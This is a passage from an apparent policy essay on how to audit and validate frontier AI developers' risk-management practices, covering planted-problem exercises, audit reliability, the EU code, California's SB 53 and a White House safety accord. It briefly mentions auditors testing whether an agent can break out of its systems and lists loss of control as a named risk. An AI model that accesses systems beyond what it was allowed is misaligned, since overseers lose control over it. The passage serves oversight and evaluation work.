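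Every set of cases also needs some false alarms, meaning worrying signs that came to nothing. Without them, a team could get a perfect result by raising the alarm every time. The score could be the share of real dangers a team flags minus the share of false alarms it flags. With ten of each, a team that flags eight real dangers and three false alarms gets 80% − 30%, or 50 percentage points. A team that flags all 20 gets 100% − 100%, or zero.

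A replay cannot reproduce the consequences of being wrong, because raising the alarm in an exercise does not risk delaying a product worth billions of dollars. So a good result shows that a team can recognise danger, but evaluators would still need to check the records of past warnings to see whether anyone listens to the team.

### How much of this anyone could validate

Researchers could check reliability fairly soon by having two audit teams visit each of nine developers separately and rate the same 50 safeguards. That would give 450 pairs of ratings, enough to calculate a useful kappa for at least the common kinds of safeguard. The audits would cost at least $18 million at level 2, which is small compared with what these companies spend on a single large model.

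Predictive validity is harder to establish. One useful measure is the time between the start of a real problem and its discovery, since logs often record both dates. A gap in Anthropic's weapons filters, for example, lasted eleven months. Researchers could test whether companies that did well in exercises and replays later found their real problems sooner. With nine companies to compare, they would detect only a strong link.

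An experiment within companies would avoid that limit. Several developers could randomly choose half of their new models for a two-week search for unfamiliar dangers, on top of their normal checks. Researchers would then compare how many problems turned up only after release in models that had the search and models that didn't. Each model would be compared with others from the same developer, so differences between companies would not matter, and releases would provide far more data points than companies. The trial in Indian textile firms reached fairly convincing conclusions with just 17 firms because it assigned help at random. A company might object to releasing some models with less checking than others, but those models would still get the same checks as they do now.

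None of these studies would show that a developer is ready for an unprecedented danger, because somebody has to invent each planted problem and every replayed incident has already happened. At best, they would show that a company is good at noticing surprises of the size that occur every few months. That would still be much better evidence of readiness for a catastrophe than a well-written framework.

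### What the rules ask for

Current rules test very little of this. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories must assess four named risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a process for identifying other risks that could cause large-scale harm, which is closer to risk anticipation than anything in the American rules.

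The rules also differ in the risks they cover. Brundage and colleagues judge that the EU code fully covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems and information security, and partly covers social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They say California's law fully covers only information security and leaves out social harms entirely. They checked their four categories against the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, and the categories fitted every serious incident among them that involved frontier AI. That is reassuring about past incidents, but Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave out slower changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, so an auditor who kept to these categories would not ask about them.

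California's Senate Bill 53 lets companies design their own practices and requires them to follow what they have written. A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, which gives it a reason to promise less. If a framework makes 20 specific promises, and each has a 5% chance of being broken in a given year, the company can expect one violation a year on average and has a 64% chance of at least one. If it instead promises only to take "appropriate measures", a violation is hard to show.

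The fine is tiny for companies of this size, so it probably isn't their main reason to be vague. Lawsuits may matter more. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). A lawyer who reads that complaint may well advise other developers to claim less about their safety. That advice would conflict with ratings such as SaferAI's, which reward firm promises. California could reduce the problem by requiring a minimum level of detail. According to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the state still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be.

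The federal approach is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor to assess whether they work, and an independent committee of the board to oversee everyone. In December the companies agreed to dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

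| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | End of 2026 |
| Bring in minimum internal standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping to the accord | End of January 2027 |

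All five are easy to check, but a company could meet them without getting better at spotting new dangers. The auditors have no deadline. An auditor who starts on 31 December could perhaps finish a level 1 audit before the board committees meet a month later, but a level 2 audit takes months. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

The accord has one advantage over a typical maturity model, because the auditor is supposed to find out whether the controls work. One aim, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, is that models do not access other systems "in unexpected ways". An auditor can test that directly by trying to get an agent to break out.

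The White House also has a framework for evaluating advanced models before release but has not disclosed its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Keeping the questions secret makes a test harder to game, but outsiders can't tell what a pass means if they don't know what the test covers.

### A shared baseline or a safety certificate

Supporters of a common standard want to start before anyone has validated one. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. They recommend level 1 audits for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the leading companies. Ziosi and colleagues, writing for Carnegie, say that regulating too early may lock in ineffective policies, while regulating too late leaves people exposed. They favour laws like California's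 partly because such laws produce evidence for better ones. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

Nobody can validate an instrument that no company has used, and the studies that would test it can't begin if each developer keeps different records. This is a strong argument for common records and common tests, but a weaker one for giving each company a maturity level.

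People may also mistake a level for a safety certificate. This could easily happen with AVERI's scheme, whose levels describe how confident an auditor is in the findings. In a level 3 audit, the auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible, but few people who see "Level 3" in a press release will know that. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before auditors publish, which is good for safety but means most published findings will be favourable.

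Something like this has already happened with the White House accord, before any auditor started work. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, treated it as if the work were finished. A minimum standard can also become the maximum once lobbyists know what to target. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how California's law became weaker after the tech industry lobbied against it, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, now says that the governor should have signed his broader original bill.

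Whether a baseline does more good than harm probably depends on what it includes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), an Oxford-led review, sorts the field's unsolved problems into three types: those where experts do not agree on the science, those where AI companies' habits conflict with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but companies have not done it. A maturity level suits the last type well. If everyone agrees that someone outside the product team should be able to stop a release, an assessor can reasonably mark down a company where no one outside that team can.

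Much of the science of risk anticipation is unsettled, so a maturity level would often turn someone's current guess into a standard. Companies would then have a reason to keep following that guess after better methods appeared. Ziosi and colleagues add that an area with few listed problems may be one that people do not yet understand well enough to see its problems. An audit may find nothing for the same reason.

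Auditors could make their results harder to misread by publishing specific findings instead of a single rating. Rather than "Level 2", they might report that the company caught 14 of 20 planted problems, that three of the six it missed involved models used only by staff, and that the result expires when the company next gives its agents a new tool. Brundage and colleagues already want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. Companies will find these reports less useful for advertising, and some may refuse to take part unless a regulator or a large customer insists.
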